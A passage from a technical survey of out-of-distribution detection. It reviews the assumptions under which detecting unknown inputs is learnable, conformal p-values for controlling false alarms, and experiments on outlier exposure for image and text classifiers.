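(Garov and Chaudhuri ask for a low error with high probability instead of on average, so their own sample size has an extra logarithmic factor.)

These sample sizes are sufficient, though a real problem may need fewer. The gap assumption lets the detector work without a list of unknowns, but if the known data fill the ten-dimensional cube evenly, the detector still needs at least 3.7 billion samples before it can accept 95% of the known data. This is because a ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has a volume of only about $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$.

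But the known data may occupy only a small part of the cube. If they lie along a straight line of length 1, ten pieces of length 0.1 cover them however many dimensions the cube has, and 74 samples are again enough. The developer does not need to know where the line is, because the detector only measures distances to samples. This is one reason to hope that detection is easier on a thin data manifold than the size of the input space suggests.

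Fang and colleagues had already shown that detection with a gap is learnable if the space of inputs is compact (closed and bounded). They add that a detector already in use, which scores an input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data, approaches the best possible error under these conditions. The cube is bounded, and so are digital images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Garov and Chaudhuri require only the known data to be bounded. Without any bound, detection with a gap is still non-uniformly learnable.

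A developer can get the bound from the sensor's specification but can't confirm the gap before deployment, because the gap depends on unknowns that haven't arrived yet. A single counterexample would refute the gap, though, and counterexamples are easy to find in raw pixels. If a distant cow covers 1% of a frame and changes those pixels by half their range, brightening the whole frame by a tenth of the range moves it twice as far from the original as adding the cow does. Assuming a gap wide enough to be useful in pixel space would therefore exclude the cow from the possible unknowns.

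Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separation may also appear in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. That is more plausible, since a network can learn to ignore brightness. But a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may also ignore whatever distinguishes a cow from both, in which case the separation disappears.

### Smooth densities

Near-OOD inputs may come arbitrarily close to the known data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is still possible if the two supports are disjoint and one of the two densities is Hölder continuous, which limits how fast it can change:

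$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}.$$

The developer has to know the constants $C$ and $\gamma$ in advance.

As an example, suppose the density of the unknowns is smooth, with $C = \gamma = 1$, and the known readings lie between 0 and 1. The density of the unknowns is zero at a known reading, so it is at most $t$ at a distance $t$ from that reading. The developer divides the interval into 50 cells of width 0.02 and accepts every cell that contains a sample. Each accepted cell holds at most $0.02^2/2 = 0.0002$ of the unknowns, so all 50 together let through at most 1%. Narrower cells would let through less, but the developer would need more samples to fill them.

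If the known data have the smooth density instead, the same calculation shows that a cell containing any possible unknown can hold at most 0.02% of the known data. The detector should therefore accept only cells in which samples are clearly more frequent than that. The first detector relies on distance and the second on density, and each is the basis of a common family of practical methods. In both cases, detection is uniformly learnable if the developer knows a bound on the known data, and only non-uniformly learnable otherwise.

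The smoothness assumption rules out the counterexample in which all the unknowns sit at one point inside a tiny gap, because a smooth density cannot concentrate probability at a single point. The assumption also excludes some ordinary faults, such as a sensor that freezes at one value.

Garov and Chaudhuri note that most standard distributions, including the bell curve, are smooth enough for suitable constants. But the support of a bell curve is the whole line, so no unknowns can lie outside it. Smoothness and disjointness are therefore harder to satisfy together than separately. The developer can't confirm either assumption beforehand, because a finite ID sample looks much the same whether or not the density has a very narrow dip, and there is no sample of the unknowns to examine.

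### Convex regions

If the known region is convex, the detector can accept the convex hull of its samples, the smallest convex region containing them. The hull lies inside the known region, so the detector misses no unknowns. In one dimension, the hull runs from the smallest sample to the largest. If 99 samples come from a continuous distribution, the next known reading is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ordered with them. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks first or last, so the average false-alarm rate is 2%.

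In two or more dimensions, the convex hull of the samples can fail to cover the known data when nearly all of the data lie on the rim of a disc. Garov and Chaudhuri fix this by also assuming that the known data have a density. The boundary of a convex region has no volume, so under this assumption it has no probability, and almost all known data lie in the interior. Any straight line through an interior point has some known data on both sides. With enough samples, the learner has found data on both sides of every such line, so the point lies within the hull.

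The number of samples needed depends on how much of the data lies close to the rim, and the developer cannot set it in advance. The adversary from the no-free-lunch theorem can still defeat a learner that has 100 samples by replacing the 300 points with tiny discs at the corners of a polygon.

Convexity, unlike the gap, is a claim about known data alone, so a developer can test it before deployment. In a convex region, the average of any two known inputs could also be a known input. Road frames fail this test in pixel space, because averaging a tunnel frame and an open-road frame pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that no road camera would produce in normal use. A developer could look for a representation in which averages are more realistic, but passing the test on many pairs would not prove convexity, and the developer would still have to assume separately that the unknowns lie outside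 the region.

### Finite inputs and other sufficient conditions

When the set of possible inputs is finite and the known and unknown distributions have disjoint supports, a detector can memorise the inputs it saw during training and flag the rest. With enough training data, it will have seen every known input that has more than a negligible chance of appearing. This is why Fang and colleagues can prove that a sufficiently large network succeeds in this setting, and that enlarging it further does no harm. For AUROC, the corresponding condition is that for every possible pair of known and unknown distributions, at least one of the available scores ranks all known inputs above all unknown ones.

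A developer can verify that the number of possible digital inputs is finite, but this helps little. The limit $M/(eN)$ applies with one cell per input, so for small colour images the number of cells, $M$, is about $10^{7398}$. The gap helps because it lets the detector treat all the inputs in a cell as one.

Fang and colleagues also consider the case where inputs are bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds, meaning that for each ID distribution, one rule comes close to the lowest achievable error both on the known data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. When it holds, the learner only has to identify the ID distribution and apply the matching rule.

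They motivate this case by noting that researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This does not quite establish the premise, because infinitely many distributions could have produced the images in CIFAR-10. Compatibility is also a condition on all the unknowns that might arrive, so checking it requires a description of them.

The third condition limits how thinly or densely the data can be spread. An equal mixture of known and unknown data must have a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in the space, relative to a reference measure, such as ordinary length, that has a finite total. If the known and unknown data do not overlap, the density of the known data is at least $2/b$ wherever they occur, and the density of the unknowns is at most $2b$. With $b = 5$, a gap one five-millionth wide can hold at most two in a million of the unknowns, whereas the gap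 in the counterexample held all of them.

A learner can use this by choosing the rule that accepts the smallest region containing all its samples. That region covers nearly all of the known region and is no larger, so it can include little else. The result also requires that the available rules include a perfect one and not be too flexible. As with smoothness, a frozen sensor breaks the condition, and the developer can't rule out such a fault by studying known data.

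Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. The results on smooth densities resolve part of it, but only for near-OOD inputs that do not overlap with the known data.

### The assumption inside methods that seem to make none

Many older detectors appear to need no assumptions about the unknowns. They learn where normal data are common and flag everything else. They rely on the assumption that most normal data fit in a small region, while anomalies need not be concentrated anywhere. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this the concentration assumption.

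"Small" and "concentrated" must be defined relative to a reference distribution. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) calls this distribution $\mu$ and uses a definition in which an input is anomalous if $h(x) \le \rho$, where $h$ is the density of the normal data relative to $\mu$ and $\rho$ is a threshold. Changing $\mu$ changes $h$, so the developer defines the anomalies by choosing both $\mu$ and $\rho$. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and density estimates based on nearest neighbours, implicitly take $\mu$ to be uniform, so the developer chooses only $\rho$.

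Suppose a sensor has a scale from 0 to 10. Its normal readings are spread evenly within each of three ranges, with 92% between 0 and 5.9, 4% between 5.9 and 6, and 4% between 6 and 10. Relative to a uniform $\mu$, the density is about 1.6 in the first range, 4 in the second and 0.1 in the third. With $\rho = 0.15$, the detector flags readings above 6.

Suppose an engineer knows that a common fault produces readings in the sliver, and so puts half of $\mu$ there and spreads the rest evenly. The densities become about 3.1, 0.08 and 0.2. With the same $\rho$, the detector flags the sliver and accepts readings above 6. The normal data and the false-alarm rate of 4% are the same in both cases.

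Steinwart and colleagues go further and prove that this kind of detection is a classification problem. Label the normal data 1, label draws from $\mu$ as −1, and give the two groups total weights of $1/(1+\rho)$ and $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The best classifier assigns the label 1 exactly where $h(x) > \rho$. A method that estimates density against a uniform reference therefore aims at the same answer as a classifier trained to separate normal data from uniformly scattered anomalies. (The result also justifies generating artificial anomalies for training, provided that the developer draws them from a suitable $\mu$.)

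In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) reach the same conclusion from the ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Flagging inputs with low $p_{\text{in}}$ gives the best detector when $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant over the support of the known data, but it can do arbitrarily badly when the unknowns are far from uniform and overlap heavily with the known data.

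The argument also applies to scores that do not estimate a density. Any positive suspicion score $s(x)$ with a finite average over known inputs optimally separates those inputs from unknowns whose density is proportional to $s(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, because the ratio of the unknown density to the known density is then proportional to $s(x)$. A developer who uses the softmax score therefore also favours unknowns that resemble known inputs about which the classifier is unsure.

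A developer who does not describe the unknowns still ends up with a detector that suits some of them and not others. Steinwart and colleagues accept that a uniform distribution $\mu$ for the anomalies may be reasonable when nothing further is known. They favor stating $\mu$ explicitly, partly because a developer can then estimate the classification error from $\mu$ and a test set of normal data, and compare detectors before deployment. That comparison does not show whether future anomalies will follow $\mu$.

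### Learning from unlabelled inputs after deployment

A system in use collects inputs that may include unknowns, although nobody has marked which they are. Blanchard and colleagues show that these inputs can replace an assumption about the shape of $p_{\text{out}}$. Let a share $u$ of the new inputs be unknown. Their density is $p_{\text{mix}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{in}} + u\,p_{\text{out}}$, so

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-u) + u\,r(x).$$

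The left side increases with $r(x)$, so ranking inputs by it gives the same order as ranking them by $r(x)$, which is the best possible order. The developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate the original ID data from the new unlabelled data, and does not need to know $u$, as long as $u$ is above zero.

This works even when unknown inputs fall among the most common known ones. In the earlier example of a sensor that can get stuck near its average, about 5% of normal readings and 47% of faulty ones lie between −0.063 and 0.063. If 10% of new readings are faulty, about 92 in a thousand will fall in that range, where the developer would expect 50. This excess is clear even though no single reading looks odd.

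If only 1% are faulty, the expected count is 54, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The error bound proved by Blanchard and colleagues behaves in the same way. The excess in missed detections, compared with the best available rule, is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{u}\,(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_n),$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_n$ shrink roughly with the square root of the numbers of ID and unlabelled samples. If the unknowns become ten times rarer, the developer needs about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

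The method replaces a description of the unknowns with two assumptions. First, the known inputs among the new data must still follow the original ID distribution, because otherwise the classifier will learn to flag ordinary drift. Second, later unknowns must come from the same distribution as those already collected. If the faulty sensor later produces readings of 5, the best detector for the earlier fault will accept them, because the unlabelled data contained no excess of readings near 5. A simple density detector would have flagged them.

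Neither assumption can be checked before deployment, since the method has no data until the system is running. Blanchard and colleagues give a statistical test that can then detect a difference between the new data and the ID data, along with a confidence limit for $u$. But the test can't tell drift from unknowns without a further assumption.

Applying the idea to image classifiers requires a more complex method. SAL, presented in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) and in the thesis by Du, first selects likely outliers from the unlabelled inputs, then trains a detector to separate them from the ID data. The selection uses gradients, which describe how training on an input would change the network's weights. SAL subtracts the average ID gradient from each unlabelled input's gradient, finds the direction in which the differences are largest overall,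 and selects the inputs whose differences lie far along it.

The accompanying theory limits both the filter's errors and the error of a detector trained on the filtered inputs. Both limits concern the unknowns in the unlabelled mixture, so neither covers a new kind that appears later. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports strong results against competing methods. Du also tests SAL on OOD datasets that were not in the unlabelled data, on near-OOD inputs, and with different shares of unknowns. The first test is the most relevant to unlisted unknowns, for which SAL has experimental support but no theoretical guarantee.

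A successor, *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025), filters by the median gradient of the unlabelled inputs. With CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the known data, its average FPR95 was 41 percentage points lower than that of KNN+, which trains on ID data alone, but only 1.3 points lower than that of WOODS, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled data. Most of the improvement over KNN+ thus seems to come from seeing inputs from deployment, and little from the particular filter.

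Guarantees can be much weaker than such results. Abbas and colleagues consider an ideal version of their filter that keeps as many inputs as there are known ones. They prove that the share of known inputs it wrongly discards is at most $u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of all inputs that are unknown, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are unknown. The filter discards 1,000 inputs, and even if all of them are known, it loses only 1,000 of the 9,000 known inputs, or 11%. Any filter that discards the right number of inputs therefore stays within the main term, even if it catches no unknowns. A guarantee that the filter catches unknowns needs a separate bound, which the paper also provides.

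### Controlling false alarms without describing the unknowns

A developer who can't justify any assumption about the unknowns can still control one of the two errors. The tool is the conformal p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply to outlier detection. The developer sets aside $n$ ID inputs that played no part in building the detector and computes their suspicion scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new input $x$ then gets

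$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 inputs set aside, $p(x)$ is at most 5% when no more than four of them look at least as suspicious as $x$. If $x$ is an ordinary ID input, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ties only make a flag less likely). Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most 5% therefore causes false alarms at most 5% of the time.

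The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new ID input and those set aside are equally likely to arrive in any order. It makes no assumption about gaps, smoothness or the number of dimensions, and it holds for any score.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of 99 inputs. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, or by about 0.2 points with 9,999 inputs. A developer uses one set for every later decision, so Bates and colleagues construct p-values with a stronger guarantee that takes the set as given. They also derive a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at all thresholds at once, which lets a developer choose the threshold after looking at the scores.

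Even when a detector has a low false-alarm rate, most of its flags can be wrong. If ten of 1,000 inputs are unknown, a rate of 5% gives about 50 false alarms, so more than four-fifths of the flags are wrong even if the detector catches all ten unknowns. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The proof is harder because the p-values all depend on the same set of ID inputs and so are not independent.

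None of this limits missed detections. A random score gives valid p-values, but at the 5% level it catches only 5% of the unknowns. A better score may catch nearly all of them, or none if they resemble ordinary inputs in the respects it measures. The share it catches still depends on $p_{\text{out}}$.

Exchangeability concerns only known data, so a developer can test it on past records, for instance by setting aside inputs from one month and checking the false-alarm rate in the next. Frames from a single drive often fail this test, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than they resemble frames from another day. But passing the test in summer does not show that known inputs will look the same in winter.

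## Experiments that train on collected examples of unknowns

Conformal p-values limit false alarms but not missed detections. Outlier exposure is meant to reduce missed detections by training the detector to reject collected outliers. These usually come from the web, so the method is useful only if learning to reject them also leads the detector to reject other outliers.

### The outlier exposure objective

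Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name and tested it on images and text. They took a trained classifier and trained it further to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big].$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the softmax share of class $c$, $k$ is the number of classes, and $P_{\text{aux}}$ is the distribution of the auxiliary outliers. The average over ID data is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a large share. The average over outliers is smallest when every class gets the same share, since an outlier has no correct class. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two goals.

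Suppose the road image with raw outputs of 5 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian is one of the outliers. Car gets about 98%, and the outlier loss is about 3.02. Equal shares would reduce the loss to its minimum of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Training therefore pushes the shares for outliers closer to equal. The detector still computes its score from the largest share, so an image with more even shares looks more suspicious.

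Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values using random noise and distorted in-distribution images, and kept the test unknowns out of both training and tuning. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors separately for each kind of test unknown.

### The ratio that the network learns

Consider an input $x$ that would clearly belong to class $y$ if it came from the ID data. It appears in the ID data with density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and among the outliers with density $p_{\text{aux}}(x)$. The objective then puts a weight of $p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{aux}}/k$ on class $y$ and a weight of $\lambda p_{\text{aux}}/k$ on each other class. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights, which gives

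$$f_y(x) = \frac{1+\lambda\rho(x)/k}{1+\lambda\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x)=\frac{p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The largest share falls as $\rho$ rises, so the detector ranks inputs by $\rho$. The best possible detector ranks them by $r(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Outlier exposure therefore produces the best detector for a world in which the unknowns follow the same distribution as the collected outliers. (If an ID input could plausibly belong to several classes, its largest share is lower for that reason too, so the ranking is only approximate.)

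Suppose a network can only distinguish between frames of open road, woodland and tunnel. The developer collects outliers from the web, and most of them are indoor photographs that the network can't distinguish from tunnels. The real unknowns are animals, which mostly appear in woodland.

| Kind of frame | Share of ID data | Share of collected outliers | Share of real unknowns | Learned ratio $\rho$ | Best ratio $r$ |
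|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Woodland | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Tunnel | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 1 |

With three classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest softmax share is 96% on open road, 87% in woodland and 47% in tunnels. If the developer allows 10% false alarms, the detector flags every tunnel frame and catches 10% of the animals. Flagging 10% of frames at random would catch just as many. Flagging half the woodland frames instead would cause the same number of false alarms and catch 40% of the animals.

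Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure. If the developer holds out some of the web photographs as test unknowns, the detector catches 80% of them at a 10% false alarm rate. Even when the test unknowns are real animals, its AUROC is 77%, not far below the best detector's 83%, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. At a 30% false alarm rate, both detectors flag all woodland and tunnel frames and catch 90% of the animals.

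The formula assumes a network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and it applies only to inputs that occur in the ID data or among the outliers. The objective gives no weight to any other input, so the score there depends on how the network generalises. That can't be derived from the loss, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that has since been withdrawn, as outliers for networks trained on small photographs. For larger photographs, they used the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22K, minus the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score, averaged over eight or nine kinds of test unknown.

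| ID data | Before outlier exposure | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

(They also report FPR95, but define it the other way round, as the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknowns. On CIFAR-10 this fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.)

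Text classifiers improved as well. With sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers, the average AUROC of a classifier for newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%. The extra training reduced accuracy only slightly, at least on ordinary test images, where the CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%.

The method also helped density models, which can fail badly at detecting images of house numbers as out-of-distribution. One model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 15.8% on this task. Further training that pushed the density of the training outliers below that of the ID images raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

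The best evidence of generalisation comes from the house-number classifier. Training it with photographs of natural scenes as outliers made it better at detecting emojis and photographed letters, so the network had apparently learned something closer to "not a house number" than to "a natural scene".

The gains varied widely between test sets, however. For the CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC rose by an average of 22 points on three kinds of artificial image, such as random noise, and by an average of 10 points on five sets of photographs. Against CIFAR-10, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-100 without overlapping, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the scene classifier, the AUROC against 69 new kinds of scene rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. This may be because a new kind of scene resembles the 365 known kinds much more than it resembles most web photographs of objects, so a network that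 ranks inputs by the ratio $\rho$ should accept it.

### Outliers that did not help

Some choices of outliers barely improved the network's ability to detect other unknowns. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the network learned to recognise the noise but detected other unknowns no better than before. Images from a generative network also helped much less than real photographs. CIFAR-10 was a poor set of outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, even though it contains 50,000 real photographs.

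The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. In the opposite arrangement, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and classes from CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUPR, a relative of AUROC that accounts for the rarity of unknowns, was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with thirty. Adding more classes barely raised it. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images barely reduced performance.

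A network can also separate outliers from ID data by an irrelevant cue. If the Wikipedia sentences are formatted differently from the newsgroup posts, the network can reject them by their formatting and learn nothing about their content. Hendrycks and colleagues found that processing the outlier text to make it more like the ID text improved detection significantly. Giving more weight to outliers that are hard to tell from ID data improved detection of the hardest unknowns but made detection of noise slightly worse.

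### A few hundred outliers, or one

If outlier exposure worked by covering the space of unknowns, it should need an enormous collection of outliers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tested how many it needs. They treated one class of photographs, such as aeroplanes, as normal and the other classes as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal images from random photographs, none of which belonged to the anomalous classes in the test.

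On thirty ImageNet classes, the previous best method had an AUROC of 91.6% without any outliers. The classifier reached 97.7% with the full outlier collection and needed only about 256 random photographs to beat the previous best. That is remarkably few for images with tens of thousands of pixel values. Liznerski and colleagues point out that a classifier trained against uniform noise would need vast numbers of noise images to fill the space of possible images.

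The design of the test probably explains part of this result. The training outliers and the test anomalies were both ImageNet photographs, from different classes, so the developer could sample almost at random from the kind of image that would appear in the test, whereas the developer of a road detector has no such population to sample.

With very few outliers, a different training objective works better. Hypersphere classification gives each image a position $\phi(x)$ in the network's internal representation and minimises

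$$\|\phi(x)\|^2 \ \text{ for normal images}, \qquad -\log\!\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) \ \text{ for outliers}.$$

The hypersphere method trains the network to place normal images near a centre and outliers far from it, and uses the squared distance from the centre as the suspicion score. An ordinary classifier only has to place normal images on one side of a boundary, and it may accept anything else that falls on that side. The hypersphere method also assumes that normal data are concentrated, so it depends less on the outliers to define the accepted region. It did better than the classifier when both were trained with fewer than about 32 outliers on ImageNet, and with fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10.

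A single well-chosen outlier gave this method an AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. But Liznerski and colleagues chose the image for each class by searching for the best test score, so no developer could have picked it in advance. They also searched for the worst images. The ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 75.5% with the best single image found and 26.3% with the worst. Training on a single image is therefore unreliable, since the wrong one can make a detector much worse than guessing. Images with colours like those of the normal class were more common among the worst choices.

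More varied in-distribution data also require more outliers. When the researchers reversed the test and treated all classes but one as normal, both methods needed more outliers to perform well.

Random photographs were much less useful for other kinds of image. Adding more of them made little difference on a dataset of textures or on MVTec-AD, a collection of factory photographs in which the anomalies are defects such as damaged screws. Even with the full outlier collection, the AUROC on factory defects was around 70% for the hypersphere method and 66% for the classifier, while the best specialised method reached about 99%. A damaged screw looks far more like a good screw than like a cat or a lorry, so a network can learn to reject cats and lorries without learning to detect a damaged screw.

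### When known anomalies hide others

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) found that training on real anomalies from the same setting can seriously harm a detector, although one might expect them to be better training examples than random photographs. The researchers trained each detector on 6,000 small pictures of tops, the normal class, and 600 pictures of one other kind of clothing, labelled as anomalies. They set every threshold to give 5% false alarms and compared the results with those of a similar detector trained on tops alone. The table shows the share of each kind of anomaly that the detectors caught.

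| Test anomaly | Tops alone | With shirts | With sneakers | With shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |

Training on shirts made pullovers easy to detect, but the detector then missed most boots, which the simpler detector had nearly always caught. Similarly, in measurements of radio spectrum, training on a narrowband attack raised the detection rate for narrowband attacks from almost zero to at least 93%, but lowered the rate for two kinds of wideband attack from 99% to 38% and 50%.

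The ratio explains why training on shirts doesn't help detect boots, but not why it should make boots harder to detect. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies resembling the normal data force larger changes in the score. The fixed false-alarm rate probably adds to the problem. When the detector is trained on tops alone, the 5% of tops it wrongly flags can be unusual in any way. After training on shirts, the highest-scoring tops are likely to be those that resemble shirts, and a boot must now score higher than they do to be flagged.

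Training on sneakers, which look quite different from tops, did almost no damage, but it also barely improved detection of shirts and pullovers. Training on both kinds of clothing combined most of their benefits, but detection of trousers, which don't closely resemble shirts or sneakers, still fell from 32% to 5%.

The amount of harm varied with the detector. One that flags images it cannot reconstruct well caught 90% of boots after training on shirts, down from 98%, but its detection of trousers fell from 59% to 7%. All the detectors in the study learned from only one or two kinds of anomaly, so the results are weak evidence against training on a broad collection. But a developer who trains on last year's incidents could have the same problem, because those incidents are likely to be few and similar.

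### Larger datasets

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), outlier exposure worked well on small images, but this success did not carry over to larger problems. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the softmax score over six test datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. The larger experiments used ImageNet and datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, where the unknowns were new classes of the same general kind. The training outliers came from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million photographs from Flickr. The score in these experiments was the largest raw output instead of the largest softmax share.

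| Unknowns | No outliers | Places as outliers | YFCC15M as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| New kinds of bird | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| New kinds of car | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| New kinds of aircraft | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |

These are the easier of two sets of new classes, and the harder sets show the same pattern. Places helped slightly on ImageNet and hurt everywhere else. YFCC15M hurt in every case, although it has fifteen million photographs of widely varied subjects. The variety therefore has to be relevant to the task. General photographs may teach a network a lot about what is not a bird, but the detector has to distinguish one kind of bird from another.

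The earlier success with ImageNet photographs is compatible with this. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their outliers for Tiny ImageNet from ImageNet-22K, and one of their sets of test unknowns also came from ImageNet, though from different classes. AUROC on that set rose from 72.8% to 97.9%. Wang and colleagues took their outliers and unknowns from different sources, which is closer to what most developers would have to do.

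### A cost to the classifier

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising known things that look different, such as a truck under snow. The paper compares a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way with one trained with TIN-597, a set of small photographs, as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions.

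This is consistent with the small increase in errors that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, since they tested on ordinary images. The results may both be true because the objective trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of realistic pictures, and a blurred or snow-covered truck may resemble some of those pictures more than the clean trucks in the ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found a loss of accuracy on ordinary images as well, so the loss also depends on the outliers and on how the developer trains the network.

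The same experiment found no gain in detecting MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits. These digits are far-OOD for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, so one might expect them to be the easiest unknowns to detect. The researchers attribute the result to how much the digits differ from natural photographs. Evidently, training on outliers can fail to help detect an unknown that is too far from them, even when it is also far from the ID data.

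### Adding a class for "anything else"

A network trained with outlier exposure still has only the known classes as outputs. A more direct approach is to add one more class and train the network to put all the outliers in it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

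The extra class does not escape the problem of the ratio. If the outliers have density $p_{\text{aux}}$ and the developer gives them weight $w$, the best share for the extra class is

$$\frac{w\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+w\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)},$$

which again rises with $\rho$ and depends on nothing else. A hamster gets a low score because animals with fur are common in the ID data and absent from the outliers.

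The researchers conclude that such a class works only if its examples share some structure and represent the unknowns that will arrive. They consider this unrealistic for driving, where the unknowns differ each time. Their test is harsh, since a developer would normally collect more than two kinds of outlier, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found large gains from using more than ten. Still, it clearly shows that calling a class "anything else" does not make the network treat it as a catch-all.

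### When a sample generalises

A detector trained on collected outliers only has to rank inputs in the same order as the best detector would, so the outliers do not have to match the real unknowns. Suppose the developer in the tunnel example replaces the web photographs with a collection that is 20% open road, 60% woodland and 20% tunnel. The learned ratios for open road, woodland and tunnel become 0.29, 3 and 2, while the real ratios are 0.14, 4 and 1, so the collection has the wrong proportions of each kind of unknown. But both sets of ratios rank woodland first, tunnel second and open road last, so the detector is the best possible one at every rate of false alarms.

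The outliers may therefore look nothing like the unknowns, provided that the network groups the two together. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment on coloured handwritten digits that illustrates how this grouping can succeed or fail. Red digits and ones of any colour counted as normal. When the training outliers were handwritten letters in many colours, the detector had an AUROC of 98%. When they were real anomalies that were all blue, such as blue zeros, the AUROC fell to 75%.

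The letters were the better training sample because they varied in both shape and colour, even though no letter appeared in the test and every blue anomaly was a correct example of what the detector had to find. The researchers also altered anomalies step by step until each detector accepted them. The detector trained on letters accepted an anomaly only once it had turned red or become a one. The detector trained on blue anomalies accepted altered digits in other colours that were neither red nor ones, so it had apparently learned that blue was suspicious rather than what made an image normal.

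The choice of outlier collection can matter little if the collection has enough of the right variety. When the same researchers replaced the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images with CIFAR-100 on the test that uses one CIFAR-10 class as normal data, the AUROC was 96.0% instead of 96.1%. But for a network that has to recognise all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Wang and colleagues found that YFCC15M worked less well than the 300,000 random images they had previously used as outliers.

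For each set of test unknowns, Wang and colleagues also measured the average distance from each unknown to its nearest outliers in the network's internal representation. Detection got worse as this distance grew, for both small and large images, and a second measure of distance gave the same result. This comparison cannot rule out that distant unknowns are harder to detect for some other reason, but the swap to YFCC15M, which changed only the outliers, also suggests that distance matters.

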